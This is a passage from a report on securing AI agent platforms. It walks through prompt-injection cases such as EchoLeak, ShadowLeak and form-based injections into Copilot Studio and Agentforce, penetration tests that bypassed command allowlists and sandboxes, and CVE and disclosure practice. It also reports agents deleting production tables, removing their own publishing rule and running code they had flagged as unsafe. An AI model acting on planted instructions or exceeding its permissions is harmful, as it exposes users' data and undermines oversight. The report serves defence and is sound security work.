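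A reverse proxy that requires a login would stop the observed attacks, because the attackers had no credentials. If only colleagues use Flowise, a firewall that admits only traffic from the company's network would also stop them. Either control only has to check whether the caller is allowed in, which an operator can do outside the platform without any information about the agent's task or the origin of its data.

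The patch is still necessary. Someone with a valid login could exploit the flaw through the proxy, as nate acknowledges, and so could an attacker who stole one. The proxy also protects Flowise only if there is no other route to it. But an operator can set up a login within minutes of learning about such a flaw, even if installing the patch takes longer.

### Agents that run on a vendor's servers

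Many companies use agents that they do not host. Microsoft 365 Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and Agentforce runs on Salesforce's. A customer cannot place a model proxy between such an agent and its model. The Hacker News points out that much of the agent's work never passes through a relay that the customer controls. It also asserts that most agents are of this kind, but gives no figures.

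Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the user's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let a stranger make Copilot reveal confidential data by sending the user an email. The attack worked when the user asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, even if the user never opened the email or clicked anything.

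Microsoft already had several protections in place. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, use Aim Labs' findings to explain why they failed:

| Microsoft's protection | What it missed |
|---|---|
| A classifier for prompt injection | The email read like an ordinary business request |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | It did not recognise every way of writing a link |
| A list of addresses from which images could load | An approved Microsoft service would fetch pages from other addresses |

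These are the same kinds of controls that operators put around their own agents, and running them inside the service did not supply the missing information. A customer's firewall would have been unlikely to catch the leak, because the user's program connected to a Microsoft Teams address that the company probably needed for its work. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside email from internal documents and basing access on provenance, which are changes only Microsoft could make.

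Microsoft fixed the service in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the flaw, and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft's official record, included in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence and gives no version number for customers to check. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Microsoft's score is higher partly because it counted effects beyond the vulnerable component.

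A related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research was even harder for customers to observe. The agent could read a user's Gmail account and browse the web, and a hidden instruction in an email could make it send private messages to an attacker. The attack, which its finders named *ShadowLeak*, sent the data directly from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the leak therefore might not appear in the records of either the user's browser or their company's computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

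CVE-2026-21520 affected Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's official record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), scores it 7.5 and tags it "exclusively-hosted-service". *Toward greater transparency* (Microsoft, 2024) explains that this tag means customers do not need to act. Microsoft began issuing such records so that customers would learn about critical cloud flaws even when they had nothing to install.

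The Copilot Studio record does not specify which check was missing. According to Capsule Security, which found the flaw, Copilot Studio combined text from a submitted form with the agent's instructions, so whoever filled in the form could steer the agent into reading customer records and emailing them out (CSO Online, *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks*, 2026).

Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour in Capsule's test but did not stop the data from leaving. According to Claw Times, the data-loss filter did not trigger because the agent used an ordinary Outlook action, which the system treated as authorised.

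Capsule found a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, where a single form could lead an agent to send out many customer records. Salesforce initially called the leak a configuration issue and pointed to an optional setting that requires human approval. Capsule replied that constant approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. According to Claw Times, Salesforce later fixed the reported case and required approval by default when agents send email.

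New flaws of this kind continue to appear. In June, Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which covers CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said it published the notice for transparency. Varonis, which found the flaw, reports in *SearchLeak* (2026) that one click could expose emails, login codes and company files. The attack combined a weakness specific to AI with two ordinary web flaws.

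"No action required" in an advisory means that the vendor has repaired the known flaw, but it does not help the customer check independently whether data left before the repair. Customers can limit the damage from the next flaw, even before anyone discovers it, by using the vendor's settings to restrict which records an agent may read, which outside forms can trigger it and whether it may send email. They can do this only if the vendor offers those settings.

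### Penetration tests of two commercial agents

Customers can rarely inspect the internals of a vendor's agent. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM Research team's authorized attacks in 2025 on two commercial agent products, which the paper does not name.

The first was an assistant that analyses reported problems in software on GitHub and proposes changes to the code. A developer starts it by adding a tag to a report. The testers showed that someone who could only write reports could influence the proposed changes. If a report contained a false error message that contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct.

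An attacker could also use the same reports to take control of the machine running the assistant. The assistant could run only certain commands, but some of these could start other programs. From the assistant's container, the testers connected to a server outside the company and reached storage that held copies of other customers' repositories.

The developers had relied on three protections:

| Protection | Why it failed |
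|---|---|
| The developer's tag counted as consent to everything the assistant did | GitHub's formatted view could hide instructions that the assistant read in the raw text |
| Lists of allowed and forbidden commands | Allowed commands had lesser-known features that could run other commands |
| The cloud's existing monitoring | The activity came from a trusted internal service, so it raised no alarm |

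OpenClaw's command policy failed for much the same reason as this product's command lists. A container with no access to outside servers or other customers' files limits the damage a command can do, no matter how it is written.

The developer's consent needs a different fix, because a developer cannot make an informed decision if the approval page omits text that the model will read. The product could show the raw text or remove hidden passages before the model receives them. Either change would give the developer and the model the same information, although the developer might still miss a subtle false claim.

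The second product let users build their own agents and add tools written in Python. Because running code was an intended feature, the testers examined whether that code stayed within its limits. The containers allowed unrestricted outgoing connections and held certificates and details of internal services. Some files also remained after a session, so one user might be able to read another's data.

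The model was a weak safeguard. It identified one requested program as possibly unsafe, but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also let users run their tools without involving the model.

In both products, basic isolation would have prevented much of the harm. Only the vendors could have added it, because they ran the servers. Eykholt and colleagues recommend restricted containers, permissions that depend on the current task, checks on inputs and outputs, and logs of the agent's actions and the observations that preceded them.

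Two products are too few to show how common these faults are. The testers also had the first product's source code, though they say a determined attacker could have succeeded without it. Their findings still show that commercial development and internal reviews had not prevented familiar mistakes.

To assess whether agent security had improved, Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw's code from February 2026. They did not retest the two products, so their work cannot show whether the vendors fixed the problems. OpenClaw had more layers of protection, but its permissions could apply to the whole platform, an agent, a session or a tool, and the rules about which took priority were complicated. An automated audit may accept a formally valid policy that does not match what the user intended.

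They also warn that an OpenClaw agent running with the user's full rights could alter the platform's settings or code. The repaired settings guard alone does not remove this risk, because an agent with an unrestricted shell might edit the files directly.

Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call, because few developers are experts in securing agents. Such a sandbox could have blocked the testers' outgoing connections from both products. It would not have stopped the GitHub assistant from proposing a harmful change in response to a false error message, because the assistant is meant to propose changes.

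## How vendors and the CVE system treat these weaknesses

A false error message that misleads a coding assistant is hard to report as a software flaw, because the assistant is working as designed. The CVE system for reporting and numbering flaws developed around mistakes in specific code, which a new version can correct.

### The path of an ordinary flaw

OpenClaw's plugin installer had such a mistake. A plugin's identifier could make it write files outside the plugin folder. A researcher reported this, and in version 2026.2.1 the developers made the installer check both the identifier and the final location. OSV's *GHSA-qrq5-wjgg-rvqw* (2026) dates the public advisory to February 17. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) listed the flaw as CVE-2026-28447 sixteen days later.

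The usual path has six steps, though their order varies:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately, so that attackers do not learn of it before a fix exists.
2. The developers triage the report. They try to reproduce the problem and decide whether it counts as a flaw.
3. A CVE numbering authority gives the flaw a number. The CVE Program authorises each of these organisations to number flaws within a stated scope, often its own products. Authorities of last resort handle products outside every other scope.
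4. The developers or the numbering authority score the severity from 0 to 10 by answering fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs a login.
5. The developers release a patch and publish an advisory that names the affected and repaired versions.
6. Databases such as the NVD add details, and scanning tools use them to warn operators who still run an affected version.

An organization other than the vendor can assign a CVE number. For example, the security firm VulnCheck assigned the number for a flaw in how OpenClaw compared secret tokens, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-28475* (2026).

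Many open-source developers publish an advisory on GitHub and never request a CVE number. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that VulnCheck tried to fill this gap for OpenClaw by asking to take on 170 advisories that had no number. One OpenClaw maintainer replied that GitHub advisories were fine at this stage, and another did not answer. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE Program, refused the request because VulnCheck had used a procedure meant for reserving a single flaw, not a supplier's whole list. VulnCheck could still request numbers one at a time.

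The missing numbers matter because most companies' scanning tools look up flaws by CVE number. A company that relies on such a tool may never learn of a flaw that has only a GitHub advisory. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads a security research team in Luxembourg, asked why anyone needs a CVE number when the GitHub advisory is already public and documented. Josh Bressers of the security firm Anchore agreed that other identifiers may be the future, but said many organisations still disregard anything without a CVE number.

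### Where a design gap drops out

The false note in the weekly report example fails at several of the six steps. At triage, the developers would find that the platform saved and loaded the note as documented. An advisory must list affected and repaired versions, but every version is affected and none is repaired. It is also unclear who should receive the vulnerability report. The mail service delivered a genuine email, the model treated a plausible sentence as true, and the platform stored the note the model wrote.

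OpenClaw's developers once published an advisory about a design decision, and the result was misleading. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) explains only that plugins are trusted code and are allowed to run commands. Yet the record has a severity score of 5.3, a command injection label and a "fixed" version, 2026.2.19. An operator who upgrades might wrongly conclude that plugins can no longer run commands on the machine.

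Few weaknesses specific to AI reach the CVE list. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used language models to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 1.57% concerned AI. Two thirds of those were traditional flaws in software that AI products depend on, such as the Flowise flaw. The remaining third, about 670 entries or 0.52% of all entries, involved attacks on AI systems themselves.

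These shares are rough. If the language models wrongly labelled one ordinary entry in 200 as an attack on AI, those errors alone would produce a number that large. The study also cannot show how common such weaknesses are in products, because it includes only those that someone reported and a numbering authority accepted. Maugeri recommends more detailed entries. Microsoft's record for EchoLeak, for example, is only one sentence long.

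### What vendors' policies accept

The vendor decides whether to accept a report before a numbering authority sees it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the published disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 64% had some way to report a flaw. About 40% of all vendors paid rewards, 16% had a policy without rewards, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

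Those 48 vendors did not agree on what counts. The table gives the number of times their policies placed a weakness in or out of scope:

| Weakness | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Talking a model out of its safety rules | 3 | 8 |
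| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept a weakness most readily when their policy describes it by the security rule it breaks, which suggests that researchers should also name the broken rule in their reports. For example, "a stranger can make the agent send a customer's records to an outside address" describes a data leak, whatever the cause. If the report says "the agent follows instructions in emails", the vendor could dismiss it as normal model behavior. None of the named categories covers a platform that fails to record who wrote a memory.

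Eight vendors excluded reports that did not demonstrate enough impact, and seven excluded behaviour they expected from a model. OpenAI argued that model problems do not fit well in reward programmes because they are not separate flaws that developers can fix directly. OpenAI, GitHub and six others direct such reports to another channel that pays nothing.

A vendor whose policy does not mention AI may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had such a policy but had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. Piao and colleagues found 115 vendors whose policies did not mention AI. Another 103 had no reporting channel or refused AI reports, but only seven of these refused explicitly.

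The overall figures are weak evidence about agent platforms in particular, because the sample includes every kind of AI company. Among data science platforms, 68% had no reporting channel, compared with 8% of model providers. The figures are also more than a year old, and over fifteen companies changed their AI policies in the first eight months of 2025.

Published policies also do not show how vendors handle the reports they receive. The head of a security company writes in Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) that vendors "almost universally" told its researchers that the flaws they had found were not the vendors' problem. The article gives no count of reports or refusals, and security companies benefit when customers doubt AI vendors. But its complaint is compatible with the policy study, because a vendor can list prompt injection as in scope and still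 reject most reports of it for lack of impact.

### The case for excluding some reports

A security policy has to treat someone as trusted. If a machine's owner may install any plugin, a report that an installed plugin can read the owner's files describes only the access that installing a plugin grants. OpenClaw therefore requires a report to show that an attacker crossed a boundary, for example by loading a plugin without authorisation or by escaping a sandbox.

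*Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* is a maintainer's account of receiving many reports that assume a break-in has already happened. In one, a web application serves files from a public folder, and the reported attack works only if someone has already put a link to the system's account list there. Such reports take time to refute. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, participants also complained of duplicate and invented findings from AI tools, and of reports so long that real flaws were hard to find.

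In the versions of its policy that circulated in 2026, OpenClaw drew the line as follows:

| Reported problem | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An installed plugin reads files or runs commands | Out of scope | The owner chose to trust the plugin |
| A plugin loads without authorisation | In scope | It bypasses a boundary |
| A prompt injection steers the model but bypasses no boundary | Out of scope | The policy excludes prompt injection on its own |
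| A steered model changes protected settings | In scope, rated high | The model is not trusted, and the guard is a boundary |
| Search returns malicious text from a memory file | Out of scope | Memory files count as the operator's own |

The fourth row comes from OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an advisory about OpenClaw's settings guard. It shows that OpenClaw's developers accept a report of an attack that begins with a prompt injection if the steered model gets past a check they built. Under this rule, a missing check can fall out of scope because there is nothing to bypass.

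Memory is the clearest example. OpenClaw's maintainers reason that anyone who can edit the memory files has already crossed the boundary around the trusted operator. That is true of someone with access to the disk, but in the weekly report example the stranger only sends an email, and the platform itself writes the note. The maintainers would probably still reject a report of this attack, because they usually close prompt injection reports without changing any code if the injection bypasses no boundary.

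OpenClaw's developers evidently considered the risk worth reducing even though it did not qualify as a flaw, since they built the trust records that stop a suspect memory file from loading automatically. An operator who reads only the advisories would not learn that older versions lacked this protection.

### The case against "by design"

Critics object mainly to the silence that follows when a vendor decides that something is not a flaw. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a weakness that researchers found in three agents that work inside GitHub's automation service. An attacker could hijack the agents and steal access keys. All three vendors paid the researchers:

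| Agent | Reward | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and updated the security advice in its documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Paid the reward |
| GitHub Copilot | $500 | First called it a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid |

The payments show that the vendors saw some value in the reports, and Anthropic's score is near the top of the scale. But none of the three vendors assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, so a company using one of these agents would have received no alert from its scanner. It would have had to notice a change in the documentation or read about the problem in the news.

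The second case in The Register concerns MCP, the common format for connecting tools to agents. A platform can start a local MCP server by running a command on the machine. Researchers argued that Anthropic's design for this puts up to 200,000 servers at risk of takeover, and they repeatedly asked for a change to the shared design. Anthropic replied that this was an explicit part of how such servers work. It added that the design "does not represent a secure default", which leaves developers to add their own safeguards.

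By then, at least ten tools that use MCP had received CVE numbers for serious flaws, but the common cause of those flaws had no CVE entry. The figure of 200,000 came from the researchers themselves. Changing the design might break tools that depend on starting local programs. But even if Anthropic was right to keep the design, a public notice that scanners can read would have reached more developers than a reply to the researchers.

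Vendors sometimes fix a weakness after initially refusing to. Salesforce first called the Agentforce leak a configuration issue but eventually repaired it. Whether a weakness is a configuration issue or a flaw depends partly on whether the safe setting is the default.

### Whether to report single prompt injections

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* opposes privately reporting individual prompt injections. It argues that blocking one does little because someone will find another, often on the same day, and that calling the problem fixed gives users false confidence. The essay proposes sharing injections openly, as researchers share malware samples instead of reporting each one to Microsoft or Apple. It would reserve private disclosure for problems in the agent's architecture.

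The comparison with malware is imperfect because a prompt injection works just as well after rewording. Defenders' tools can use a malware sample's shared digital fingerprint to recognise exact copies, but a shared list of injection texts would stop fewer attacks. Public examples still show customers what an agent can do when a stranger controls it, which is the main reason the essay gives for publishing them.

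Private reports also achieve more than the essay's title suggests when an attack relies on several weaknesses. No patch could rule out the prompt injection in EchoLeak, but Microsoft fixed the other weaknesses the attack needed before the details became public. If Aim Labs had published the email immediately, attackers could have used it while customers had no way to fix the service themselves.

The essay and OpenClaw's policy agree that a single text that fools a model does not deserve an advisory. The essay recommends that researchers instead report the missing check in the architecture, but OpenClaw's scope rules often exclude such reports.

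### The CVE system in late 2026

The organisations behind the CVE system spent 2026 coping with a growing number of submissions. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, used to add details such as product lists and severity scores to every entry. In April, NIST (2026) announced that it would do this only for priority entries. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but was still falling behind.

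Every CVE still appears in the NVD, but those outside NIST's priority group may go without details indefinitely. NIST moved its backlog of entries from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It always prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, but this does little for OpenClaw's operators because, according to the tracking website Radical Notion, none of OpenClaw's CVEs are in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

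NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. Customers could compare Microsoft's score for EchoLeak with a lower one from the NVD, but for a similar flaw today, someone would have to request the second score by email. This matters most for agents that run on a vendor's servers, where the vendor is often the numbering authority, the author of the record and the only party able to inspect the flaw.

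In August, NIST asked the public how it should modernise the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* lists seven subjects for comment, including risk assessment, data standards and how to distribute information, with responses due by October 13. The agency is also building an AI tool to help complete entries. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), NIST also asks whether the current identifiers, product names and severity scores are still sufficient. Researchers could respond by proposing ways to record design gaps, though NIST has not committed to any.

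The July forum was mostly about using AI to find flaws in ordinary software, but some of the discussion also applies to agent platforms. Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys called for CVE entries that show how several flaws combine (CVE Program, 2026). Such an entry could have linked the separate advisories for OpenClaw's three-fault chain. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it is hard to find someone responsible for flaws in shared components and abandoned projects. Participants supported better data but reached no clear agreement on wider changes to the CVE programme.

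In September 2026, CISA published a framework for the quality of the CVE Program, covering its governance, participation, technical systems and records. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the proposed measures include the share of records that meet defined criteria and how often records need correction. CISA set no targets or deadlines. By then the programme had published more than 67,000 CVEs that year. Better records would help operators patch known flaws sooner, but they would not help with weaknesses that never receive a CVE number.

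The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, took the step most specific to agents. The CVE Program authorised it as a numbering authority in April. The association's announcement, *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), limits the initial scope to flaws in its own software tools, so it cannot yet number a flaw in OpenClaw or Copilot. The association is also organising research with other numbering authorities on how to coordinate reports about agents.

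### Why counts for one product disagree

Published figures for OpenClaw range from just over ten CVEs to nearly 700. *ASTELD* (2026) reports the low figure and more than 100 advisories for the first five months after OpenClaw became popular. It notes that other trackers reported larger totals because they grouped records differently.

Later counts come from *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), which collected advisories in order to test code scanners, from *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of GitHub's advisory database, and from two undated pages by Radical Notion, including Radical Notion's *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*. With the figures from Gooding and from Suwansathit and colleagues, they give this picture:

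| Date of count | What it includes | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 10, 2026 | Advisories on OpenClaw's own GitHub page | 255 | Gooding |
| April 15, 2026 | Advisories since January 31 | 470 | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| May 15, 2026 | Published advisories since January 31 | 602 | *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* |
| September 23, 2026 | Only advisories that GitHub had reviewed | 629 | *Agents on the Patch Path* |
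| Undated | CVEs for the main software package | 401 | Radical Notion |
| Undated | CVEs for all products under OpenClaw's name | 680 | Radical Notion |

The count rose from 255 to 602 mainly because time had passed. The September count leaves out advisories that GitHub had not reviewed, so the much smaller rise to 629 does not prove that researchers had stopped finding flaws. The figure of 680 includes related products, such as a companion program for Windows, and records under the platform's former name, Clawdbot. If the tracker's figure of 401 is right, numbering authorities have since cleared much of the backlog that VulnCheck complained about in February.

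*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) drew on OpenClaw's public issue tracker instead of advisories, collecting 358 issues labelled as security-related. The researchers checked them by hand and kept 180 as concrete reports, so counting by label alone would have roughly doubled the total.

Errors in the databases add to the confusion. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 5,171 GitHub advisories for many projects. According to GitHub's data, 32.9% of the advisories with a CVE number were missing from the NVD, but a direct check of the NVD found that 0.8% were missing.

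Even a correct count combines entries that aren't comparable. OpenClaw's clarification about plugins counts as one advisory, although it reports no mistake in the code. The faulty name checks in its message channels count as 13, although they share a cause. A platform's failure to record who wrote a memory isn't included in any of the totals.

Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer who runs a public tracker of OpenClaw's flaws, added the version that fixed each flaw after other researchers pointed out that readers could mistake the number of advisories for the number of unfixed flaws. Operators can compare those versions with the one they have installed to see which known flaws remain. They can't use this comparison to detect a gap that no version has fixed.

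## Records and registers for gaps that have no patch

A security team may know about a weakness that has no CVE number and no fixed version. Its scanner has no entry to match, and its incident log has no place for something that has not happened yet. The team therefore needs a third kind of record:

| Record | What it describes | Who needs it | When the work ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a product | A mistake or missing check in a named product | The vendor and everyone who runs the product | Operators have installed a fixed version |
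| Standing gap in a deployment | What one organisation's agents can do beyond what they should | The people who run those agents and whoever accepts the risk | Access or controls have changed, and a test confirms it |
| Incident | What happened on one occasion | Responders, the people affected, and designers of tests and defences | Responders have contained it and informed those affected |

The weekly report example could produce all three. The platform's failure to record who wrote a note is a weakness in the product, even if the vendor does not accept it as a flaw. A company that lets this platform email any address has a standing gap, and a report sent to a stranger would be an incident. Limiting the recipients would narrow the company's gap but would not protect other users of the product.

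### A record for a standing gap

In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) propose a record for "agentic posture vulnerabilities", their term for standing gaps in the use of coding agents. The record compares an agent's mandate with its effective authority. The *mandate* is what instructions, tickets and company policy authorise the agent to do. The *effective authority* is what the agent can bring about with its tools, credentials and network access, given the controls that work in practice.

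One example is an anonymised case from a real company. Three developers had switched off their agents' approval prompts to work faster, and their machines held credentials that could reach the production database. During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables there. Both tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the company lost no data and did not class the deletions as incidents. But no control would have stopped an agent from deleting a critical table instead, and closing the two alerts would not have changed that.

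A standing gap has to meet four conditions:

1. The combination of settings and access persists beyond a single event.
2. It applies to a kind of task that people approve or routinely expect.
3. The agent can cause a serious effect.
4. That effect exceeds the mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence to establish who caused it and what it affected.

Poor logging alone does not qualify for a record if the agent cannot do anything serious. A platform that sends company reports to an address it found in a note of unknown origin probably does qualify, so an operator can open a record even if the vendor has rejected a report of the same weakness.

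An agent's mandate is often unclear. Permission to use a database tool, for example, does not authorise every command the tool accepts. The available evidence may support an action, count against it or leave the question open, and Salomon and colleagues want a person to review the open cases.

The most useful part of the proposal is its rule for closing a record. The record closes only when tests on every affected system show that the agent can no longer cause the effect, can cause less of it, or must first pass a reliable check. Adding an alert for the command that deletes tables would not be enough to close it. The alert would catch a repeat of the two deletions, but the agent might damage the database with a different command in its next task.

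Salomon and colleagues also let someone close a record by explicitly accepting the risk. Keeping the record open and marking it "accepted" seems safer, because the agent can still do the same damage. Their format gives each exception an expiry date, which is easy to miss on a closed record.

No one has yet shown that these records improve security. The proposal is a position paper with one case, whose logs are confidential. Its authors work for a company that develops security technology for coding agents. They suggest testing whether teams that use the records assign owners more often, verify more closures and see fewer repeats than teams that handle only alerts.

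### A coding agent that can edit its own settings

In Li and colleagues' audit, three coding agents could write to their own settings files when running without the usual restrictions. Suppose a company has 20 developers who use such an agent. The settings file contains a rule that stops the agent from publishing software packages, and each developer's machine holds a token that allows publishing. The company might fill in Salomon and colleagues' eight fields as follows:

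| Field | What it should contain | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and class | A stable identifier, a title and the type of gap | GAP-014: agent can switch off its own publishing rule; unsafe configuration |
| Exposure window and scope | First and latest confirmation; affected agents, accounts and machines | First seen October 12, 2026, last confirmed November 30; 20 machines and their publishing tokens |
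| Mandate | The tasks and policies that define what the agent may do | Tickets ask for code changes; only the tools team may change agent settings |
| Effective authority and gap | The serious effect within reach and the missing control | The agent can delete the rule through its shell, and its next session can publish packages |
| Evidence | Settings, test results and related alerts or incidents | In a test on October 14, an agent deleted the rule and a new session published a dummy package; no known misuse |
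| Owner and disposition | Who must act, the current status, temporary controls and their expiry | Owner: head of tools. On 18 machines, a container makes the file read-only. The head of engineering accepts the risk on the other two. Both arrangements expire January 31, 2027 |
| Remediation | The change in authority or control that the gap requires | Put the last two agents in containers; issue tokens only for approved releases; ask the vendor to load rules from a place the agent cannot write to |
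| Closure evidence | Proof that the change works across the whole scope | On all 20 machines, an agent fails to change the rule and a new session still cannot publish |

The October test included a second session because the platform might have ignored the changed file.

The read-only file is an outside protection, so under the closing rule it would be enough to close the record if it worked on every machine. But it protects only one location, and an update could make the platform read its settings from another. Because the record has an expiry date, someone has to check whether that has happened. The team should also repeat the test after each update, even if the record has already closed.

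Short-lived tokens would also narrow the gap. The agent on an unprotected machine could still delete its rule, but it could publish only while a token for an approved release was valid. The platform change is to load the rules from a protected place, which only the vendor can do for every customer. The format has no field for a report to the vendor, so the company should add one.

### One report for several vendors

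Some weaknesses affect more than one vendor. All three coding agents in the same audit loaded a forged transcript record as a message from the user. Someone who discovered this would have to find and fill out a separate form for each company to report it.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Developers wanted to know the exact model, its version and how the user had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text.

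FLARE-AI is an open-source form meant to feed these systems. It works in four steps:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last leads to guidance on where to report the material, because even submitting it as evidence may be illegal.
2. The form shows only the questions relevant to that kind of case. Six fields are compulsory, and the long version has up to 30.
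3. FLARE-AI produces a report in a format that other software can read.
4. The reporter downloads the report or sends it to chosen recipients. If it names several products, the form suggests their developers, along with coordinators and incident databases.

For the forged transcript record, one submission could reach Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The report should state the version and settings of both the platform and the model.

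The definition of a flaw covers many design gaps because it includes conditions that allow a violation of an explicit or *implicit* policy. A reporter therefore does not have to show that the code departs from its documentation. Vendors still apply their own rules to the reports they receive, but if one rejects a report, FLARE-AI allows the same report to go to a coordinator such as CERT, a centre that handles flaws affecting several vendors.

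Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions of the reporting system with real flaws they had found. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### What incident registers contain

Incident registers collect events that are already public. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source, including advisories, research, news and court records. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records from 2022 to 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation.

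Many of these "incidents" harmed nobody. EchoLeak is in the registry as a demonstrated attack, because no source documented harm to a customer. A coding agent's reported deletion of a live database at Replit in July 2025 counts as real harm. The way a case became public largely predicts which kind it is:

| How the case became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in actual use | 110 | 92 |
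| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Real harm occurred in 81 of them (24%). That share depends heavily on which sources are included. It rises to 31% without the website that supplied the most records, and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

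The registry helps find kinds of failure that tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks. Every InjecAgent case starts with an attacker's text, so the benchmark has no cases like the registry's 92 failures without an attacker. It also covers only three of the registry's 12 kinds of system or component, and memory stores are among the nine it omits.

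The registry lacks much of the information needed to judge outside protections. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish whether a control held or failed, and the level of tool access is unknown in all 487. Attacks that a control stopped also rarely become public. An operator therefore cannot use the registry to find out how often attackers got past a proxy or a sandbox.

One person assigned or settled the labels. A second person checked them all but could see the first person's choices, so the check does not measure independent agreement. The authors' employer sells agent security products.

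Manifold Security, another company in this business, keeps a smaller list of incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the list held 59 publicly reported incidents on October 30, 2026. The median time from an agent's first action in the incident to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% (about seven incidents) gave the exact model and version.

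Without those details, another company cannot easily tell whether it runs the same combination of model and platform, and researchers cannot determine whether a later version fixed the problem. The 70-day figure excludes incidents that companies have not disclosed, so the typical wait for public information could be much longer.

### Why registers give no rates

The number of cases in a register depends on three quantities:

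disclosed incidents = agent runs × incidents per run × share disclosed.

A register contains only the incidents that vendors disclose. For example, two vendors' agents might complete the same number of tasks, with 20 incidents at the first vendor and 60 at the second. If the first vendor discloses half of its incidents and the second discloses one in ten, the register lists ten for the first and six for the second, although the second vendor's agents failed three times as often.

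Comparisons within a register can mislead in the same way. In Kumar and colleagues' main analysis, 8% of records for agents that needed approval involved real harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. This gap is weaker evidence for approval prompts than it looks, because 23 of the 25 records for agents that needed approval came from reported flaws and research demonstrations, which seldom involve real harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the shares involving real harm ranged from 34% to 45%, with agents that needed approval at 41% and fully autonomous ones at 45%. Even these adjusted figures rest on very few cases of real use with approval.

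To estimate an incident rate, researchers would need the number of agent runs and a way to find unpublished incidents. Vendors have some of this information for agents on their own servers, but possibly nobody has it for agents that people run on their own machines.

### What an incident report would need to record

Registers cannot recover facts that nobody saved at the time. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to propose what a report about a compromised agent should contain. Several of the proposed items would help with the weekly report:

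| Item to record | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|
| Data read and written, including memory | When the platform saved the note and which later session read it |
| Provenance of outside data | That the new address came from a stranger's email |
| Chain of delegation | Which person or agent started the job that sent the report |
| Trust boundaries | Whether the platform was supposed to treat email and memory differently |
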